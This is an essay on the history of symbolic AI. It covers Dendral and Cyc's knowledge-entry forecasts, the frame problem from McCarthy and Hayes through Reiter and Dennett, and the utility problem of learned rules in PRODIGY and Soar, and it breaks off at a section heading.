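Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, helped build Dendral, an early expert system that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) used Dendral to show how knowledge can replace search. For one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, they counted the structures that Dendral still had to consider as it applied more knowledge of chemistry.

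| Knowledge applied so far | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Topology (how atoms can connect in space) | 42,867,912 |
| Plus valences | 14,715,814 |
| Plus rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Plus first principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Plus rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Blind search would need a machine 43 million times faster to get the same result. On Moravec's trend, that would take about 38 years, whereas Dendral's builders could talk to chemists. The example slightly overstates the value of knowledge, because most of the reduction comes from the last row, where the rules interpret an extra measurement of the sample. Some of the gain therefore comes from new data about one molecule.

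But somebody has to put the chemists' knowledge into the program. Lenat and Feigenbaum described "laborious manual knowledge entry", in which people carefully codify each piece and place it in a data structure. This is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It was tolerable for many narrow tasks. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent at such a task, and that as many again would bring it close to a full expert. Experts often could not state their rules in advance, so the builders let the program make mistakes and had the experts correct them.

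The labour produced nothing broader, however, because each system simplified the world in its own way. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, people can see that the machine can still handle large parts, though small ones might fall through. A typical factory-scheduling program cannot work this out because it has no description of the machine at that level of detail. Joining it to a hundred other expert systems would not help unless something connected their separate descriptions of the world, and the authors thought this would require most of common sense.

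Contrary to the design-error explanation, they also argued that AI already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that intelligent behaviour did not require a sophisticated control structure still to be discovered.

### Why more heuristics were not enough

Lenat could restart AM by adding heuristics, but the effect never lasted. *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, summarises the arithmetic behind this. Each of AM's discoveries drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so $N$ heuristics give roughly $N$ discoveries. EURISKO was supposed to escape this limit by finding its own heuristics, but the rules for finding them ran out too.

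Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the programs' methods "were probably adequate" but that the programs started with too little knowledge. They compared EURISKO and AM to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that knows little has little to relate new ideas to and no good way to tell which generalisations will be useful.

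Broad knowledge was supposed to help mainly through analogy. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, give the example of treating medicine as warfare. A program that has matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons may find a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within. If the rule has no medical counterpart, the program can propose one and use the existing matches to fill in most of it. EURISKO had once done something similar, according to a passage from Lenat that Liu quotes. It found that symmetry was desirable when designing chips, and later made its war-game fleets symmetrical too, citing its experience with chips.

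One such transfer is encouraging, but it doesn't show that transfers become more frequent as a program learns more. The plan for Cyc depended on that. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a graph of it, which can be written as

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = h + \ell(K)$$

where $K$ is the amount the program knows, $h$ is the rate at which people enter knowledge by hand and $\ell(K)$ is the rate at which it learns by itself. They expected $h$ to stay fairly constant and $\ell$ to keep rising with $K$. The threshold comes where $\ell(K) = h$, and from there the program adds more than its typists do. It would first learn by reading and talking with people. After reaching the limit of what humanity knows, it would have to do experiments and make discoveries of its own.

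The graph placed every program written by then, including AM and EURISKO, at the far left, where the learning curve is almost flat. This was consistent with the theory, but it meant that there were no measurements from the part of the curve where the theory predicted a rise. Cyc was meant partly to provide those measurements.

### How Cyc was meant to use common sense

Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team went through a desk encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. An article on coke, the fuel, says that people use it to extract metal from ore. It doesn't say that the metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore, because any reader can work that out.

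Lenat and colleagues give an example of how such facts could make an expert system less brittle. Under one medical rule, if a doctor asks a patient "do you have $x$?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has $x$. The rule fails when patients lie, and in an ordinary expert system someone has to keep an up-to-date list of the things people lie about. In Cyc, the expert only has to explain that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc already has a chain of more general concepts above querying, including communicating and remembering, which require that the listener understand the message, that the speaker want to convey it, and that the memory be accurate.

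Cyc collects and negates these conditions to get a list of ways the rule can fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to give the true answer, or may have remembered wrongly. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply. Cyc can also discount the possibility that the doctor asked a misleading question on purpose, since patients receive a service from doctors. Nobody had to anticipate any of this when writing the medical rule.

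Adding knowledge to Cyc was supposed to get easier as the collection grew, because someone adding a concept could copy the most similar existing one and change only the differences. The team planned to encode about 400 very different articles with great care, after which 10 to 50 lightly trained people would encode the other 99% of a 30,000-article encyclopedia by copying and editing existing entries. In 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles.

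They also named results that would count against them. If the representation language kept needing additions, for example, they would have to redesign it. If they could not represent some of every kind of knowledge within a few years, they would rethink the entire project. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported that new facts were taking less and less work to enter, but he gave no figures.

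### Forecasts and results

Lenat repeatedly predicted dates by which learning would replace hand entry. By 1995 the project had about a million handmade statements (Lenat 1995, *CYC*), but the switch to learning had not yet happened.

| Year | Source | Forecast or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues | Most of the encyclopedia entered between 1988 and 1993 |
| 1987 | Lenat and Feigenbaum | Under a million frames (records of one concept each), for 200 person-years, $50 million and about a decade; then perhaps a decade of learning from language |
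| 1989 | Lenat | Half a million entries so far; 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, when Cyc would learn mostly on its own |
| 1995 | Lenat | About a million hand-made statements after 100 person-years; still "moving toward the transition point" |
| 2025 | Liu | About 30 million statements after 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million; no sign of general intelligence |

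In 1989 Lenat gave "September 1, 1994" as his tongue-in-cheek answer to when machines would learn. Thirty years after that date, Cyc still had fewer statements than he had forecast for the end of 1994. It had cost four times as much money as the 1987 estimate and taken ten times as much labour.

These shortfalls would matter less if learning had begun to speed up, so the rate of entry is a better test. The first million statements took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year (about 40 per working day). The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or a little over 15,000 per person-year (about 60 per working day). If $\ell(K)$ had passed $h$, Cyc would have been adding more statements by itself than its staff did, and the total per person-year would have risen much faster. The increase of about half over three decades looks like the result of giving the staff somewhat better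 tools.

The calculation is crude, because many of the later person-years must have gone into software and work for customers. Lenat also had a good reason for calling the number of statements a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and under a single rule any two of them were more or less separate unless one was a kind of the other. This rule replaced up to a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The team could therefore reduce the count while adding to the program's knowledge, by finding better general rules. But that does not explain why Cyc failed to learn on its own, because if a million general statements could replace many times that number of specific ones, Cyc should have reached the threshold sooner.

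People were still adding knowledge to Cyc when it reached commercial customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc was meant to return the patients and the reasoning used to select them. The developers had to add new medical information and build a new interface for the project. Expert-system builders had done much the same work in the 1980s.

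Liu reaches a similar judgment about Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s. Its known commercial products relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and Liu found no evidence that common-sense knowledge gave them an advantage over products from companies such as Oracle and IBM. Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. Cycorp kept much of its work secret, so a large internal success could have gone unreported, but the company was selling the product and had a strong reason to publicize one.

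Lenat gave conflicting accounts of Cyc's odds. In 1989 he fully expected it to set off a great revival of machine learning. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 knowing they had little chance of success. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, he says that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. If that was his estimate for Cyc, failure was the expected outcome, and it should lower confidence in his theory less than if success had been likely.

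### What faster inference did and did not change

Cyc also needed computing power, because it had to find the relevant facts among millions. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries can be paired to make a trillion one-step inferences. Thirty million entries allow 900 trillion, and each further step in an argument multiplies the possibilities again.

The team dealt with this mostly through Cyc's design. They separated what Cyc should know from how it should reach conclusions quickly, using a general logical language for the first and specialised reasoning modules for the second. A module for inheritance, for instance, can follow links from "dog" to "animal" without trying any other rule. By 1989 Cyc had two dozen specialised inference methods, which Lenat preferred to a single general procedure. By 1995 the designers had given up completeness, so Cyc could miss a conclusion that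 followed from its own facts. Lenat accepted this in return for efficiency and a more expressive language.

Meanwhile, Moravec's trend implies that computing power for the same money grew by a factor of 100 million over 40 years. Even if the real gain was a hundred times smaller, Cyc's computers became a million times more powerful for the money. Cyc also had better inference methods. This counts against the simplest compute claim, that a symbolic program of this kind would take off once the machines were big enough.

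Cyc's result counts less against the claim that EURISKO itself needed a faster computer. EURISKO generated and tested new heuristics, so faster hardware would have given it more trials. Cyc was limited for most of its life by how fast people could type in knowledge, which a faster processor would not have changed. Sutton argues that hand-entered knowledge leads to a plateau, so he would have expected Cyc's result.

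### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He accused them of jumping from broad intuitions about knowledge to specific engineering plans, with no account of what knowledge is or how symbols in a machine come to be about anything in the world. An encyclopedia means something to its readers because they bring their own understanding to it, and digitizing it and adding entries does not give it that understanding.

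Smith also argued that the meaning of a representation depends on the situation and on how someone uses it, so a store of explicit statements leaves out much of what people know. Cyc's history partly supports his argument. The team first put all its statements into one pool and tried to word them to hold in any context. This caused trouble, because even "you can usually see people's noses" is false in the dark. Lenat says the team then attached each statement to one or more contexts, such as total darkness or driving a car, and recorded the assumptions behind each context.

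Those contexts were themselves further explicit statements, so Lenat had accommodated Smith's point about context without conceding the rest of his argument. Smith thought that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. Cyc mostly didn't, and the comparison with EURISKO suggests that this mattered. EURISKO didn't need a body to do its best work, which was on the war game, but it did need the simulated battles that tested its ideas. Cyc could detect contradictions between its statements, but it had no similar test to reveal when consistent statements were wrong.

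### Short of data or badly designed

Someone who blames a lack of knowledge can fairly say that Cyc never had enough data. Even at 20 tokens each, its 30 million statements come to 600 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the several trillion that language models train on. Cyc's statements were more carefully chosen than Internet text, but they still covered only a small part of what people write about. Long after Cyc began, Feigenbaum (2003) still saw a shortage. He thought that language programs had superb models of grammar but lagged in connecting words to real-world meanings, and that vision programs lacked breadth of knowledge.

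Text became plentiful during Cyc's lifetime, which weakens this defence. Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that an online encyclopedia would be of little use, since the AI of the day could draw practically nothing from raw text and people would have to re-represent the contents by hand. They expected this to change once Cyc knew enough to read, but it didn't change enough to matter. While the supply of text grew enormously, Cyc remained short of data in the only form it could use, which its designers had chosen.

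Cyc's designers chose explicit statements because these let Cyc explain its conclusions and let people correct a single fact, and because in 1984 nobody had a working way to learn broad knowledge from text. But in their 1985 plan they assumed that AI researchers already understood representation and inference well enough, and this turned out to be wrong in several places. The original language of frames and slots could not easily express "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or one country's belief about what another wanted. The designers replaced it with an extended form of predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic. They also dropped the numbers that had expressed how certain each statement was, because dozens of people were making up figures that nobody could keep consistent.

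These changes partly answer McCarthy's question about MYCIN. A large symbolic system can survive the replacement of its foundations, as he had guessed, but people had to replace them. EURISKO had sometimes made new slots for itself, while in Cyc the staff made the major repairs to the representation. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023), the creator of the Mathematica software, wholeheartedly agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but he treats Cyc as an experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

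So Cyc's failure is much stronger evidence against Lenat's remedy than against his diagnosis. He may have been right that a program needs broad knowledge before it can learn quickly, but wrong that people could supply enough of it as hand-written logic. The later success of language models fits this view, since they get broad knowledge from training on text and store it as learned numbers.

The diagnosis is still doubtful for AM and EURISKO in particular. EURISKO won its tournaments with 146 typed-in concepts and almost no common sense. In mathematics, knowing that water flows downhill would probably not have let AM use CANONIZE a second time, because the code could not recognise the structures involved. Lenat would answer that distant analogies supply new ideas. He could have tested this by running EURISKO's discovery rules with Cyc's knowledge base and comparing the hit rate with EURISKO's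 original one. The applications he listed in 1995 included database cleaning, email routing and spell-checking, but not discovery.

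## The frame problem and what kind of failure it is

Every fact people add to a symbolic program is one more thing that an action might change and that the program has to search through when it decides what to do. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and some critics have treated it as the reason symbolic AI failed. The name covers two problems. Logicians largely repaired the first, which was a fault of notation. The second is the problem of deciding which facts are relevant, and it is a better candidate for a fault of design.

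### Stating what does not change

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the original problem in 1969, while working out how a program could plan by formal logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the call would go through until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

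The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Someone paints a red object blue inside a house, then moves it to the garden. Suppose a logician has written two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving it gives it the new position. These rules imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The logician has to add a "frame axiom" that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and another that painting it leaves its position unchanged.

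Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so $M$ actions and $N$ changeable facts require almost $M \times N$ frame axioms. With 100 actions and 100 facts, that is up to 10,000 axioms. At 50 bytes each, 10,000 axioms would have filled the half megabyte that AM had for all its knowledge and working data. A bigger memory could have held them easily, but someone would still have had to write them. At the rate Cyc's staff entered their first million statements, one person would need a year to write them.

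### Reiter's repair

An obvious remedy is a default rule that an action doesn't change a fact unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. So researchers developed non-monotonic logics, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn when new premises are added.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that these logics gave weaker conclusions than intended. Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. Everyone expects Fred to die. In that version, his death is the only break after the loading from the default that facts stay the same. In another version, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which also involves only one break.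 Merely keeping such breaks to a minimum does not favor either version. Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem did not depend on which of the logics they used.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a solution in ordinary logic. He wrote one successor-state axiom for each changeable fact, covering every way in which that fact can start or stop being true. For colour, it looks like this:

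$$\text{Colour}(x,c,do(a,s)) \iff a=\text{paint}(x,c) \;\lor\; \big[\text{Colour}(x,c,s) \land \neg\exists d\,(a=\text{paint}(x,d) \land d \neq c)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in $s$. In words, an object has colour $c$ after an action exactly when either the action painted it $c$, or it was already $c$ and the action did not paint it another colour.

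The words "exactly when" make the axiom cover actions that leave the color unchanged. If $a$ is "move to the garden", the first alternative fails because moving is not painting, and the second reduces to whether the object was blue before. It was, so it is still blue. The same axiom gives the right answer for the other 98 actions without mentioning any of them. With 100 changeable facts, the logician needs about 100 such axioms instead of 10,000. The logician also has to state that actions with different names are different actions, and when each action is possible. An axiom gets longer if many actions affect its fact, but the total length depends on the number of effects, and most actions have few.

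The method also handles the Fred example. The axiom for "loaded" includes firing and unloading as ways the gun can stop being loaded, but not waiting, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it.

Reiter's solution requires someone to know all the ways each fact can change. If moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the logician has to replace the colour axiom rather than just add an exception. Reiter qualified his solution with the word "sometimes" in his subtitle, and indirect effects need further work. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list other limits of the basic formalism, which has no simultaneous actions, continuous movement or hidden events. Researchers have since extended it and found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

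Some of the difficulty did involve computing time. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it. A program with 100 successor-state axioms may still have to apply all of them after every action, which makes 10,000 applications for a plan of 100 steps. But most symbolic programs avoided this work too, by changing only the affected parts of their data, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy.

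The technical frame problem is poor evidence for either main explanation of the stall, because people solved it with a better notation rather than faster machines or a new architecture. Lenat did something similar when he broke EURISKO's heuristics into slots.

### Dennett's robots

Philosophers took the name and used it for a broader problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers their objections only superficially related to the original problem. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's story, in *Cognitive Wheels*, about a robot called R1. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but fails to work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

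The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant.

With successor-state axioms, R1D1 would not have needed its proof about the walls, but it would still have had no help picking out the bomb. Dennett argues that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it. He adds that even if R1D1 knew the correct probability of every detectable effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon, it would still have to find that one number among the others.

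This is awkward for the missing-knowledge explanation, because Lenat wanted to give programs far more knowledge, and every addition gives them more to sort through. How much that matters depends on what the program has to check. Suppose a program has 30 million statements, about as many as Cyc had by 2025, and can make a million checks a second.

| What it checks after each action | Time needed | Time on a machine a million times faster |
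|---|---|---|
| Every statement | 30 seconds | 30 microseconds |
| Every pair of statements | 14 years | 7.5 minutes |
| Every group of three | 140 million years | 140 years |

Facts often matter only in combination, so one pass through the statements is not enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, and the position of a spoon changes because the spoon was in the cup. If one pass were enough, better hardware would have removed the problem, since computing power grew far faster than Cyc's collection, which grew about thirtyfold between 1995 and 2025.

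The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there was no limit, fixed in advance, to what could turn out to be relevant. His purest example was analogy, which uses knowledge from a field that had seemed unrelated. Lenat was relying on analogy when he hoped that Cyc would learn about medicine from warfare.

A program does not have to go through every pair. A search engine can find all the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, because it has an index. But the encyclopedia notes that a person typed in those two words. A robot would have to work out for itself that it needed to think about bananas and mandolins.

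McDermott pointed out that people also overlook consequences of their actions. A program that only has to match them can set a rough limit on its search and accept some mistakes. Fodor replied that this leaves open where to set the limit. That is a fair philosophical objection, but an engineer only needs a limit that works often enough. For the symbolic programs, the practical question is whether people could write rules that set the limit well.

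Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, thought that rules could not tell a program what matters in a given context. To apply such a rule, the program must first recognise the context. It can do that only by picking out the features that matter, which requires another rule, and so on without end. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus blamed the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations. On this view, a program built on that assumption would fail on any machine.

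Dennett had a more practical complaint about programs that rely on stored stereotypes of familiar situations. They do well until something unexpected happens, and then they can't recover until a designer improves them. This is another case of brittleness, and EURISKO was in much the same position between Lenat's morning inspections. The complaint shows that nobody had yet written a set of relevance rules that could repair itself, but it does not prove that hand-written rules must always fail.

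### What an edit leaves intact

A program that edits its own rules faces both problems. Each edit is an action that might change the behaviour of any other rule. Successor-state axioms help only if someone can list everything that could affect each rule. That list is short for the colour of a box, but for the usefulness of a heuristic it might include edits to other heuristics, to the slots it reads, or to the way the program scores results. No general procedure can determine what every edit will change, because mathematicians have proved that none can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. This may be partly why EURISKO's edits to its control code always caused bugs.

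A designer can divide the program into pieces so that most edits cannot affect most rules, and Lenat's slots partly achieved this. The other approach is to make the edit and test the result. If EURISKO had replayed 100 battles after each change to a fleet-design rule, at 2 to 30 minutes a battle, each test would have taken between 3 and 50 hours. On a machine 10,000 times faster, it would take between 1 and 18 seconds. With a good test, extra computation can make up for poor judgment about what an edit affects, but EURISKO had no comparable test for whether a mathematical concept was worth having.

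EURISKO also had some restrictions that let it ignore most tasks with little computation. Lenat gave each broad topic, such as games or number theory, its own list of tasks, called an agenda, and the program worked on one topic at a time. When a heuristic proposed a task about palindromes, EURISKO followed the links from palindromes to more general concepts and put the task on the agendas for number theory and aesthetics. However, EURISKO could only follow links that were already in the program.

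EURISKO faced what Lenat called the "half-frame problem" when it chose a task from its agenda. It rated each task by the reasons for doing it, and those reasons could go out of date as it made discoveries. In principle, it might have had to recalculate every rating before each choice. But reasons often went stale, while new ones rarely appeared during the choice itself, so a rating could fall but would almost never rise.

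Suppose the top three tasks have ratings of 800, 750 and 700. EURISKO rechecks the first, finds that its rating has dropped to 600, and puts it back lower down. It then rechecks the second, which has dropped only to 740. That is still above 700, and the ratings below it can only have fallen, so the program can stop checking. Two checks are enough here, however long the agenda is.

The method takes little computation because change goes in only one direction. Lenat's restriction made it easy to choose among tasks with known reasons, but when a discovery made an old task more promising, one of EURISKO's heuristics had to supply the new reason later, or the task could stay near the bottom of the agenda. Edits to rules are even harder to handle, because an edit can make other rules better or worse.

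### Whether learned models solve the problem or avoid it

A language model has no list of sentences to go through after each event, so one could say that the frame problem never arises for it. Physics World quotes Dreyfus making a similar claim about the kind of AI he favoured, which he said would show why the problem "doesn't occur". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the related symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to be connected to the things they stand for. Language models may also circumvent the problem of working out what is relevant. People mostly write down what they think is worth mentioning, so a model trained on their text learns from many human judgments about what matters.

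*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a written prompt and gave it to 13 models without worked examples. A prompt can show whether a model picks out sensible considerations when asked, but it is a weaker test of whether the model would notice the bomb on the wagon halfway through a long task.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate finding relevant knowledge from using it. They gave people short accounts of sports tournaments and asked them to judge the athletes and predict later matches. In the hardest experiment, the accounts included details added by 20 other people, such as a pulled shoulder muscle or an energy drink. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B,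 and those of a hybrid system in which the same model proposed the relevant factors and wrote a small probabilistic program relating them. Ordinary statistical inference then produced the hybrid's answer.

The hybrid matched people's judgments better than the language model alone, most clearly when the accounts contained the added details. Wong and colleagues suggest that language models are relatively good at retrieving relevant information and worse at combining it consistently. In some cases, the model alone gave a fast runner's single loss more weight than all the other evidence. But the hybrid had a weakness similar to EURISKO's, because it could not account for an injury's effect on later matches until the researchers gave it an example of ordering events in time. The researchers expected leading reasoning models to do better than Llama, and they measured agreement with people rather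 than accuracy.

If this is right, learned models have gone a long way towards solving the part of the problem that Dreyfus thought hand-written rules could not solve, partly by using far more computation. Llama-3.1-70B uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, which takes roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations. A PDP-10, at a million instructions a second, would have needed about 39 hours per token, even with enough memory. The approach needed both a different design and machines that Lenat didn't have.

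Not everyone thinks that training on text is enough. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that AI systems should learn what is relevant from feedback as they act in a physical or abstract environment. The proposal is not a result, but EURISKO got feedback of this kind from its simulated battles, and its best work came from them.

Some learned models still have difficulty keeping track of what has changed, for reasons unrelated to frame axioms. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) examines this difficulty in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Information in a transformer flows from its early layers to its later ones. After reading about a day off work and a fishing pole, the network may work out only in its later layers that "bank" means a river bank, and the early layers cannot use that conclusion when they process the next words. Models can work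 around this by writing out their reasoning, since the written words become new input. The paper objects that such inferences should not need extended thought, since people make them automatically.

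## Learned rules that slow a program down

Critics of symbolic AI worried that a program with more knowledge would have more to search through. Researchers could test part of that worry by timing a program, letting it learn new rules and timing it again. Several programs of the 1980s ran slower after learning, because checking a learned rule can take more time than the rule saves. Researchers called this the utility problem. If every large collection of rules had this effect, a self-improving symbolic program would slow down as it learned, and a more powerful computer would not fix the problem.

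### How Soar and PRODIGY turn experience into rules

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell built Soar as a general problem solver. It stores long-term knowledge as if-then rules and keeps facts about the current situation in working memory. Soar repeatedly compares all its rules with working memory and applies every rule whose conditions hold. If the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar has reached an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it.

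Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, described how the program learns from these subgoals. Suppose working memory contains facts A to F when an impasse occurs. One rule derives H from C and D, another derives I from E and F, and a third uses H and I to derive J, which resolves the impasse. Soar traces J back through these rules until it reaches facts that were there before the subgoal began. It then stores a new rule, called a chunk:

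$$C \land D \land E \land F \;\rightarrow\; J$$

The chunk leaves out A and B, which played no part, and the intermediate steps H and I. Soar also replaces some specific objects with variables, so the chunk covers similar cases. The next time such a case comes up, the chunk supplies J at once, without an impasse.

Steven Minton's PRODIGY, a planning program, did much the same by explanation-based learning. After solving a problem, it picked out a choice that had worked or failed and proved why, using a description of the problem area and of its own workings. It kept only the conditions that the proof needed and turned them into a rule for selecting, rejecting or preferring such choices. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell (1987) had PRODIGY learn from failures and from goals that interfered with each other, as well as from successes. In *Book Review*, an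 assessment of Minton's 1988 book on the program, Zito-Wolf (1991) wrote that most of the useful rules came from failure and interference.

### When a correct rule costs too much

A rule derived by proof is correct if the description behind it is correct, but it may still be a bad bargain. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, required the total benefit of applying a rule to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton expressed this as the rule's utility:

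$$U = s f - m$$

Here $s$ is the average time the rule saves when it applies, $f$ is the fraction of checks in which it applies, and $m$ is the average time needed to check, or match, the rule.

A rule that steers the program away from a dead end might save 200 milliseconds each time it applies. If it applies to 2% of decisions, it saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. But if the program takes 5 milliseconds to check the rule at every decision, the rule's utility is −1 millisecond, and learning it slows the program down even though the rule is correct.

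On a computer ten times faster, the rule saves 0.4 milliseconds of search per decision but takes 0.5 milliseconds to check. It still slows the program down, because the faster processor speeds up the checking and the search that the rule avoids equally. If a better matching method cut the checking time to 0.5 milliseconds on the original computer, the rule would save a net 3.5 milliseconds per decision instead of losing time.

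Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The program first learned rules from training problems. Then, during a settling period, it estimated each rule's utility and discarded those with low utility, typically keeping about 20% of the rules. On new problems of increasing difficulty, it ran two to three times as fast as it did without learning, and close to its speed with rules written by people.

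He also examined how much the filter contributed, and how much came from compression, a step that simplified a rule's conditions to make them faster to check. Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical to PRODIGY's performance. So learning made the program faster only because it discarded most of what it learned. Other planners had similar trouble. *COMPOSER*, a paper proposing a statistical filter, lists four studies in which learning made planning worse, including earlier work by Minton.

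The filter could credit bad rules with some of the savings that came from good ones, which led PRODIGY to misjudge both. PRODIGY also had help that a program working alone would not have had. Minton arranged its training problems from easy to hard, because simple problems produced the most useful rules and long ones produced rules too specific to be worth keeping.

In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), Oren Etzioni attributed PRODIGY/EBL's success to the problems it was given. It did well where it could explain its choices without an explanation that looped back on itself. He predicted that STATIC, a program that got its rules by analysing the description of a problem area, could match it in some cases. Where that works, practice adds nothing that is not already in the description.

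### Five rules that quadrupled the work

Chunking sped up most of the tasks that people gave Soar. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found only four exceptions among several dozen, but some of these were severe. On the magic square puzzle, Soar learned five rules that cut the number of actions it took by a factor of 6.6 but made each action 25 times slower, so the time spent on matching rose fourfold.

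Five rules are too few for their number to matter. The trouble was that a single rule can match in a huge number of ways. In one of Tambe and colleagues' examples, Soar looks for a path between two points on a grid, and each point has four neighbours. With some guidance, it finds a path of four steps after considering 16 possibilities, four at each step. The chunk it learns applies to *any* two points joined by a path of four steps, which makes it admirably general. But the matcher has no guidance. It builds every partial path from the starting point, 4 of one step, 16 of two, 64 of three and 256 of four, or 340 in all. For a path of $p$ steps, the number is

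$$4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^p = \frac{4^{p+1} - 4}{3}$$

This grows so quickly that a machine a million times faster could handle paths only about ten steps longer in the same time.

Tambe and colleagues put the conditions of each rule in the best possible order, which reduced the computation needed to match the troublesome rules by a factor of two to three. They argued that neither a better matcher nor any amount of parallel hardware could remove the exponential growth in general. Matching such rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

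Restricting what a rule could express removed the growth. In the original version, a point could have several neighbours under the single label "connected". In the restricted version, each label could have only one value, so a point had one neighbour each under "up", "down", "left" and "right". A rule learned from the path up, right, up, right can match in only one way from a given starting point, and the work of matching it rises in proportion to its number of conditions.

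The restricted rule covers only that one route, so Soar has to learn $(p+1)^2$ of them to cover as many pairs of points as the general rule did. The formulas of Tambe and colleagues imply that matching the whole set still takes less computation than matching the general rule.

| Path length | Partial matches for one general rule | Restricted rules needed | Partial matches for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
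| 4 steps | 340 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 steps | about 1.4 million | 121 | 1,210 |
| 20 steps | about 1.5 trillion | 441 | 8,820 |

Without the restriction, learning 11 general rules raised Soar's running time on the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame, from 29 to 35 seconds. With it, Soar learned 86 rules and the time fell from 27 seconds to 9. On the magic square, the restricted version still needed only five rules, and the time fell from 13 seconds to 3. The comparison slightly favors the restricted version, because the researchers hand-picked the extra practice problems that filled the gaps in its coverage.

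The restriction also made more work for programmers. For instance, they could no longer represent a scene as a simple set of blocks and had to use a chain in which each block pointed to the next. This was a design fault, and people fixed it by changing the representation.

Soar's designers could not have copied PRODIGY's filter without giving up some of their principles. They did not let Soar examine its stored rules, so it could not identify the ones that slowed it down. They also ruled out a fixed filter in the underlying code because they thought it would eventually do harm in a case they had not foreseen.

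### Matching a hundred thousand rules

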